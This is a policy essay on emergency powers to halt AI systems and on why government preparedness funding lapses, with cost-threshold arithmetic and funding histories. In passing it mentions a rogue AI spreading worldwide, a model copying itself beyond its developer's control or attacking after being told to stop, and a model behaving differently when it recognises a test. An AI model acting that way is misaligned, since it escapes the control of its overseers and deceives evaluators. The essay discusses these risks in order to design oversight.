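The main cross-country evidence suggests that giving governments wider powers does not reliably save lives. In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared the emergency provisions in national constitutions with deaths from natural disasters. After allowing for the severity of each disaster, they found more deaths where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency, especially where a state of emergency was easier to declare. They had not expected this, and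 thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

The finding casts some doubt on the assumption that more authority means a better response, but it doesn't show that the powers themselves killed people. Countries with weak institutions may be more likely both to adopt sweeping powers and to handle disasters badly, and statistical adjustments cannot fully separate the effect of the powers from the effect of weak institutions.

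Studies of COVID-19 reached similar conclusions. Amanda Edgell and colleagues examined 144 countries in *Pandemic backsliding* (2021) and found no sign that governments lowered their death rates by violating democratic standards. In the United States, Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared businesses across boundaries where the rules differed. Visits fell by 60% early in the pandemic, but legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the fall, because most people stayed at home by choice. Orders therefore had much smaller benefits and did much less economic damage than their supporters and critics claimed.

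The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's second report (2025) cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. At the value used in British public accounts, those lives are worth about £50 billion. But ministers already had the legal authority they needed, under a 1984 public health law. They acted late because they had not prepared a lockdown policy and were slow to decide on one.

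Laws written during the crisis had their own problems. Parliament passed the long and complicated Coronavirus Act in under a week. It let police detain people who might be infectious, but when prosecutors reviewed the charges brought under the Act, they found the charges had been wrong, often because there was no evidence of infection. The lockdown rules took effect on 26 March 2020, but MPs did not vote on them until May.

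### Can a government act too early?

Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that fear of AI catastrophes could make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers "before any actual emergency occurs" (Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*). The danger is real because predictions of an AI catastrophe are hard to disprove, so an official can always point to a possible enormous disaster and claim to have passed the threshold. If the disaster would cost £3 trillion, a 0.1% chance of it is enough to justify a halt costing £3 billion, and nobody can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from zero.

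Frazier's objection applies better to some proposals than others. The powers in the Kill Switch Act apply only after an incident has occurred. California's recommendations also include a power to cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI, which the state could use before anything had gone wrong. That power is closer to ordinary regulation than to an emergency measure, and legislators should debate it as regulation instead of attaching it to a shutdown power.

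Courts may do little to limit emergency powers. A lecture published by LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that AI crises could justify sweeping action by American presidents, because judges have deferred to the executive in emergencies from the Civil War to the aftermath of 11 September 2001.

Supporters of new powers reply that governments will act in a crisis whether or not they have prepared a law for it. Without one, officials would have to stretch old laws or put private pressure on companies, and outsiders would struggle more to see who had decided what. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI wants "well-defined government response capabilities, in place before the next major incident". Britain's experience in 2020 supports this argument, because Parliament had little time to examine the powers it was granting.

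The two sides agree more than they seem to. Frazier worries about vague powers used on weak evidence, and Arnold wants powers defined in advance. They would probably still disagree about whether officials should be able to act when the chance of disaster is only 10% or 15%. The arithmetic supports letting officials act then, provided the first step is short and easy to reverse.

### An order that nobody can carry out

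Emergency powers over AI are worth little if governments have no practical way to use them. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND considered how governments might stop a hostile AI that had already spread around the world. One option was to cut off the global internet. No government or company controls the whole internet, which consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks designed to route traffic around failures. A cutoff would therefore need cooperation between many countries and companies, and it would disable many of the services people need in an emergency. The AI might also keep running on machines that were already offline.

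If an order has only a chance e of working, it enters the formula like this:

threshold = C ÷ (e × A)

If the £3 billion halt has an even chance of success, the threshold for ordering it rises from 10% to 20%. With a one-in-ten chance, the threshold reaches 100%, so officials should not order the halt even if they are certain the threat is real.

Shutting down a model is most likely to work while the model is still on its developer's computers. The Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to do this, but it would do little about a stolen copy or an open model that thousands of people had downloaded. Cloud companies could help with those cases if officials had authority over the companies and a response team had contacted them beforehand.

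### How to make a power worth more

The calculation depends on whether the law includes defined triggers, expiry dates, compensation and rehearsal. The table applies some of these features to the same alarm, which has a 15% chance of being real.

| Version of the halt | Threshold | Expected gain at a 15% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Three days, certain to work | 10% | £1.5 billion |
| Two days lost to legal argument, so it averts only £20 billion | 15% | £0 |
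| Works half the time | 20% | −£0.75 billion |
| Works nine times in ten | 11% | £1.05 billion |
| Backup services halve its cost | 5% | £3 billion |
| One day, extended only if the threat proves real | 3.6% | £3.2 billion |

Clear triggers for emergency powers save days that officials would otherwise spend arguing about whether the law applies. The best triggers are observable events, such as a model copying itself to computers its developer does not control, or continuing to attack a third party after being told to stop. A fixed list of triggers could miss a new kind of emergency, just as Britain's influenza plans did not fit COVID-19. Legislators could add a general clause for unforeseen threats and require a second person, such as a judge, to approve its use.

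An expiry date can make an emergency power more useful as well as limiting government. A one-day order costs £1 billion if the alarm is false. If the threat is real, officials extend the order to three days and still avert the full £30 billion. This lowers the probability of a real threat needed to justify an order from 10% to 3.6%, so officials can act on much weaker evidence. It works only if one day is enough to find out whether the threat is real and officials are willing to let the order lapse if it isn't. If they extended every order to be safe, the threshold would return to 10%.

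Any extension of an emergency order should also need approval from someone other than the person who gave it. American national emergencies end after a year unless the president renews them, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in November 1979 for more than four decades. Britain's requirement for a vote in Parliament is a stronger check.

Compensation moves the cost of a halt from one group to another without reducing it, but it can change how people behave. When the British government slaughtered livestock to stop foot-and-mouth disease in 2001, it paid farmers more than £1 billion. A farmer who expects payment has less reason to hide a sick animal, and an AI company might report an incident sooner if doing so would not ruin its customers. But paying a developer for a halt caused by its own carelessness would give it less reason to be careful. A fairer rule would compensate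 customers in every case, and the developer only if the alarm was false and the developer was not at fault.

The central treasury should pay the bill for a halt. If the department that ordered the halt had to find £3 billion from its own budget, it would hesitate even when a halt was clearly justified, because it would pay the whole cost while the public received the benefit. Publishing the cost of each order would still give officials a reason to avoid careless ones.

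Rehearsal raises the chance that an order works. In the table, when the chance of disaster is 15%, an order that works half the time is not worth giving, while one that works 90% of the time gains £1.05 billion. If exercises raised the success rate that much and such an alarm came once every ten years, they would be worth about £105 million a year, far more than they would cost. Officials and companies should practise the whole sequence, including switching customers to a backup, on a real service for a few minutes at a quiet hour. This would test the concern about business continuity in TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) and give a better estimate than the guessed £3 billion.

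## Why does preparedness funding lapse, and what has kept it in place?

Preparedness funding tends to lapse because governments raise it after a crisis, often with one-off money, and then let annual budget decisions and inflation reduce it. The main American grant for public health preparedness lost about 60% of its value between 2002 and 2024. Reserve funds and multi-year budgets have sometimes protected money for longer, but they do not guarantee that trained staff stay. Voters get much of the blame for the decline, on evidence that is weaker than it first appears.

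### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra studied county results from the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they added up federal disaster spending in the three years before the election, separating relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning. They compared each county with itself over time, allowing for national swings, disaster damage and the previous vote.

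Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points for the president's party, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Neither preparedness spending nor relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris, had a detectable effect on votes, so voters seemed to reward only payments to individuals. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

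To find out what the neglect of preparedness cost, Healy and Malhotra estimated how much damage it prevented. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles went with 0.105% less damage in the next cycle:

damage avoided: 0.105% × $47.0 billion = $49.4 million

extra spending: 1% × $670 million = $6.7 million

damage avoided per dollar: about $7.37

They assumed that the protection wears out by 6% a year and discounted later savings at 4% a year. Together these make each cycle's saving worth about 68% of the one before:

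$7.37 × (0.68 + 0.46 + 0.31 + …) ≈ $15

The $15 figure is rough, with a range of about $3 to $27 from statistical uncertainty alone. The calculation also treats 0.105% as the effect of a 1% rise in spending, although the underlying measure was the logarithm of one plus dollars per person. Correcting for that would lower the $15 to about $11 or less. The next dollar would probably also save less than the average one, because governments tend to do the most urgent projects first.

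Healy and Malhotra looked separately at programmes meant to improve the response to a disaster, such as training for firefighters, and concluded that other kinds of preparedness accounted for the reduced damage. This matters for AI because an AI response team is more like firefighter training than a flood wall. However, Healy and Malhotra counted only damage to property and crops, so they would have missed any lives that better-trained responders saved.

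Later researchers have challenged the idea that voters do not want preparedness. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) describes a study in which people favoured spending 48% of disaster funding on preparedness, far more than the United States currently spends. Majorities supported this investment regardless of party, education or trust in government.

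The surveys and the voting data can both be right. People who take a survey learn that they have a choice, while most voters never hear that officials have strengthened a levee. Voters may also have a good reason to withhold credit, since a 2019 model by the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty showed that even sensible voters may favour relief if they cannot tell useful prevention from waste. On this view, better evidence that a programme works might do more to protect its budget than a campaign to make voters care.

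Limited evidence suggests that visible preparedness wins votes. In the late 1990s the federal emergency agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and residents in the work. In the 2000 election, the change in the vote share of the president's party was about 1.9 percentage points more favourable in the counties with grants than elsewhere, although other differences between the counties might explain this. Public attention can fade quickly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, 2% of the city's voters called hurricane protection their top concern.

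### One American grant from 2002 to 2026

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, Congress began paying health departments to prepare for emergencies. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, runs the Public Health Emergency Preparedness grants, which pay for laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency staff in 62 states, cities and territories.

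The table combines award totals from CDC's *Public Health Preparedness* for 2002 to 2007, CDC (2010), HHS's *FY2013 PHEP Funding*, CDC's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Cooperative Agreement (PHEP) Program* for 2014, and GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026) for 2024. The last column shows these totals adjusted for US consumer price inflation.

| Financial year | Grants ($ million) | One-off supplements included ($ million) | Grants in 2024 prices ($ million) |
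|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 918 | None listed | 1,600 |
| 2003 | 970 | 100 (smallpox) | 1,650 |
| 2004 | 850 | None listed | 1,410 |
| 2005 | 963 | 100 (pandemic influenza) | 1,550 |
| 2006 | 991 | 225 (pandemic influenza) | 1,540 |
| 2007 | 897 | 175 (pandemic influenza) | 1,360 |
| 2010 | 698 | None listed | 1,000 |
| 2013 | 584 | None listed | 790 |
| 2014 | 612 | None listed | 810 |
| 2024 | 654 | None listed | 650 |

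Without the supplements, the grants fell from $918 million in 2002 to $722 million in 2007, a cut of 21% before inflation. The supplements kept the total fairly steady until 2007. By 2013 the grants had lost half their original value. Over the next decade they rose slightly in cash but kept shrinking in real terms, even though COVID-19 struck during that period.

Emergencies can also take money from preparedness. In 2016 the government diverted about $44 million from these grants to fight the Zika virus, and Congress replaced it only months later. Funding for a sister programme for hospitals fell from $515 million in 2004 to $255 million in 2016, according to Homeland Security Today's *States’ Public Health Emergency Preparedness Impacted By Budget Cuts*.

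Congress appropriated $735 million for the main programme in both 2025 and 2026, more than the programme awards in grants. For 2027, the Trump administration requested $350 million, according to CDC budget tables. NACCHO's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Labor-HHS Bill* (2026) reports that a House committee instead approved $750 million in June. The programme may have survived partly because every state receives some of the money, though the same committee proposed cutting the sister programme, which also benefits hospitals in every state, from $307 million to $70 million.

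The effects of the long decline in funding are hard to judge. The health department has defined 15 capabilities that a prepared health system should have, such as large-scale testing for new pathogens. But GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the department does not collect or analyse information on whether grant recipients can meet them. Without that information, neither supporters nor critics of the grants can show how much preparedness the money has bought. During wildfires in 2023, Washington state used a delivery system it had built with the grants to send out air cleaners within 24 hours of each order. Individual successes like this don't show how well the country as a whole would cope with a pandemic.

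### What happened after COVID-19

Congress responded to COVID-19 with large but temporary funding. Trust for America's Health (2024), a non-profit that campaigns for public health funding, reports that a programme that tracks diseases by their genes received more than $1.7 billion in 2021, compared with its regular budget of $40 million a year. Health departments also received $3 billion to hire staff. A network that tests sewage for viruses had more than $500 million in temporary funding, but the proposed 2025 budget included only $20 million to continue it. In 2023 Congress also took back some unspent money, including about $430 million for tracking diseases.

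Some of this decline was reasonable, because a country needs less virus testing after a pandemic than during one. But temporary money is a poor way to pay for permanent capacity. A health department that hires a laboratory scientist on a two-year grant may lose that person just as they become useful.

CDC's regular budget held up better. The Congressional Research Service (2026) puts it at between about $6.5 billion and $8 billion a year from 2011 to 2021. It then rose, and was $9.2 billion in 2026. But Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026) reports that CDC lost about 28% of its workforce between autumn 2024 and May 2026. An agency can therefore keep its budget and still lose much of the capacity that budget is meant to fund.

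Cuts can also come in the middle of an emergency. When the government cancelled CDC grants during the Texas measles outbreak of 2025, officials in Lubbock had to pause some of their response, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Cost of Cutting American Science*.

The United States cancelled mRNA vaccine projects for a different reason. In May 2025 the health department ended its support for Moderna's bird flu vaccine, and in August it began winding down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that such vaccines did not protect effectively against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and influenza. Many scientists disagreed, citing the deaths that COVID-19 vaccines had prevented and how quickly manufacturers can adapt the technology to a new virus.

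People still remembered the pandemic in 2025, but the dispute was about the vaccines used in it, so reminding them of the danger would not have saved these projects. A second funder did help one project. In December 2025, the international vaccine coalition CEPI agreed to pay up to $54 million towards a late-stage trial of Moderna's bird flu vaccine.

### What the year 2000 problem can and cannot settle

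The usual example of the preparedness paradox is the repair of computers before 1 January 2000. The US Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and governments spent about $100 billion on this work. Some failures still occurred, such as a hospital computer in Sheffield that miscalculated pregnant women's ages and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of Down's syndrome. But no major service collapsed, which could mean either that the repairs worked or that the danger was small.

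Comparing countries and organisations that prepared heavily for the Y2K bug with those that did little gives more evidence about whether the spending was needed than the lack of major failures does. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending was unnecessary, because countries and small organisations that had done little also had few serious problems. Italy, Russia and South Korea are common examples of such countries.

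The comparison is a good reason to question the last and most cautious part of the spending, but it is weaker evidence about the whole $100 billion, because the countries that did little benefited from work done elsewhere. An Italian company that installed a repaired version of an American program was protected without paying for the repair. Some of these countries also relied less on computers. Comparing firms within one country avoids part of this problem, especially if they used the same software and one repaired it while the other waited for it to fail. But the firm that waited might have had simpler systems, which would explain both why it waited and why it had few problems.

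Engineers had better evidence before the year 2000 arrived, because they could set a computer's clock forward and see what broke. When Chrysler tried this at a car plant, the security system shut down and no one could get in or out. A record of such tests could show which repairs were necessary without waiting for a disaster. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be to recreate a known fault in a copy of a hospital's or bank's system and compare the damage with and without the response team. This would work for a faulty update, but it would be much less reliable for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

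### How officials appraise rare, severe risks

Official appraisal rules can help a preparedness programme win its first budget, but they do little to protect it later. Under the Green Book, the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, officials should appraise risks by their expected losses. When an input is uncertain, they should also calculate its "switching value", the point at which the preferred option changes. If the probability of a crisis is unknown, its switching value is the programme's break-even probability.

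The 3.5% discount rate that Britain used until 2026 included 1 percentage point for the chance that a disaster would wipe out a project's benefits. This makes sense for a road, which may be worthless after a nuclear war, but less sense for a programme meant to limit the disaster, because its future benefits count for less as the danger grows. Without that percentage point, £100 million of benefit 30 years away would have counted as £48 million instead of £36 million. The effect is small for an AI response team whose benefits would come within a few years.

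In the United States, Circular A-4 sets out how agencies should analyse major regulations. Under the 2003 version, agencies should include a formal analysis of probabilities when a rule would have effects of more than $1 billion a year. If an agency cannot value the benefits, the circular recommends a break-even analysis, which the Department of Homeland Security has used for counter-terrorism rules. A 2023 revision lowered the main discount rate to 2% and added guidance on accounting for risk aversion. President Trump revoked the revision in January 2025 and restored the 2003 version.

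Neither the American nor the British rules on cost-benefit analysis prevent a gradual lapse. Circular A-4 covers regulations, so Congress can halve a preparedness grant without a cost-benefit analysis. In Britain a new AI response unit would need a business case, but freezing its budget for ten years might not involve any single decision large enough to require another.

### Which funding designs have lasted?

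Annual grants pay for the staff and routines that preparedness depends on, but they are easy to reduce and hard to plan around. On 10 June 2025, the Wisconsin Department of Health Services learned that CDC planned to cut the base of its preparedness grant by 25% for the year beginning 1 July, according to the department's *PHEP Grant Award Update*. The department would also receive only part of the money at first.

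A multi-year budget can delay a funding lapse. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for Project BioShield, which buys drugs and vaccines against biological, chemical and nuclear attacks. Companies needed to know that the government would still have money when their products were ready. The guarantee did not ensure good purchases. Officials cancelled the first big contract, an $877 million order for an anthrax vaccine, after the company missed a deadline. When the ten years ended, Congress provided only about $255 million for 2014, less than half the earlier yearly average. Funding later recovered and reached $850 million in 2026.

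Legislators can still take money out of a dedicated fund. The Prevention and Public Health Fund, created in 2010, should have grown to $2 billion a year by 2015. Congress repeatedly used it to pay for other things, and Trust for America's Health calculated in 2024 that the cuts would total $12.95 billion by 2029.

Reserve funds have a mixed record. Congress created the Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund in 2019 and has used it against Ebola, mpox and COVID-19. The fund receives $25 million in a typical year and keeps what it does not spend. In March 2026 it still held $541.3 million, according to Legis1, while an older fund for public health emergencies held $56,508 because Congress had not added money for many years. Officials can draw on the newer fund at the start of an outbreak, but by then it is too late to train the people they need.

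#### The pandemic bonds

After the West African Ebola epidemic, the World Bank tried to solve the problem with insurance by setting up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility for the world's poorest countries. In 2017, investors and insurers agreed to provide up to $425 million if an outbreak met certain conditions. Most of this came from $320 million of bonds, whose buyers received interest but would lose some or all of their money in a severe outbreak.

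For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these conditions:

- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began;
- there were at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in developing countries;
- more than one country had at least 20 deaths;
- laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of cases;
- cases in developing countries were growing exponentially.

The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The outbreak first met the growth condition on 31 March, but checking this required data up to 13 April. AIR Worldwide, the company that calculated the result, reported on 17 April that the outbreak had met every condition. On 27 April the World Bank divided $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus, among 64 countries. According to WSJ's *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020), the payout was due on 15 May, 15 weeks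 after the WHO's declaration. The last of the money reached the countries by the end of September.

Donors received more than the $107.2 million they had paid in premiums, but a single payout does not show that the price was fair. The delay was the more serious fault, because money helps most while an outbreak is still small. Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, blames the growth condition in particular. Slightly different case numbers could easily have prevented any payment, even in one of the worst pandemics in a century.

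The facility also held cash that a committee of donors could release at its discretion. This cash provided $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and the money arrived within days of approval. The insurance paid nothing for the second outbreak, which killed more than 2,000 people, because too few people died in any neighbouring country. The World Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020.

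An AI version would be even harder to design. Investors would want a precise trigger, such as the number of hours a service was down, and a new kind of incident might cause great damage without meeting it.

#### The Pandemic Fund

The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, pays for preparation instead of response. It gives poorer countries grants for laboratories, surveillance and staff. In its first two rounds it awarded $885 million to projects in 75 countries. That is less than 3% of the $31.1 billion a year that the World Bank and the WHO consider necessary for preparedness worldwide. Applicants in the first round asked for more than $2.5 billion and received $338 million.

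The fund has met a demand, and it requires countries to plan across human and animal health. It is too early to know whether the projects have made outbreaks smaller. The fund depends on voluntary donations, and its grants typically last about three years, so countries will have to find their own money to keep the new staff.

| Design | Example | Did the money last? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
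| Annual grants | US preparedness grants | Lost about 60% of their value from 2002 to 2024 | Inflation and late decisions |
| Multi-year budget | Project BioShield | Yes, for ten years, then fell by more than half before recovering | A sudden drop when it ends |
| Dedicated fund | Prevention and Public Health Fund | Partly | Legislators can spend it on other things |
| Reserve fund | Rapid Response Reserve Fund | Yes, $541.3 million in March 2026 | Does not maintain trained staff |
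| Insurance | Pandemic bonds | Three years, with one payout | Slow and complicated trigger |
| International grants | Pandemic Fund | Too early to tell | Depends on donors |

These programmes differed in purpose and size, so their results do not prove that one design is best. They suggest that a government needs at least a steady budget for people and exercises, and a reserve that officials can use quickly in a crisis.

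### Does AI funding fit the same cycle?

British funding for AI fits the first half of the cycle. Within months of the breaches of summer 2026, the government announced a response unit and new money for testing and cyber defence. But the AI Security Institute already existed, so the incidents do not explain all the spending. In the United States, the same incidents led to several bills but no settled budget for the federal testing centre.

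It is too early to tell whether AI preparedness funding will decline. The American preparedness grants kept most of their value for about five years, partly because new scares led to supplemental funding. AI funding could also last for several years and then decline.

Frequent incidents might protect funding for AI incident preparedness. A response unit that helps with a serious cyberattack every month has recent work to show ministers, while a pandemic team may wait ten years. But AI incidents could also push spending towards the latest scare, as happened with smallpox and influenza, while the unit's basic budget shrinks.

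Inflation may be a bigger threat to AI programmes than to public health ones, because AI specialists' pay can rise much faster than prices in general. Suppose a testing body has a fixed budget of £60 million and its cost per specialist rises by 8% a year. After five years the budget would pay for about a third fewer specialists, even though ministers had never cut it.
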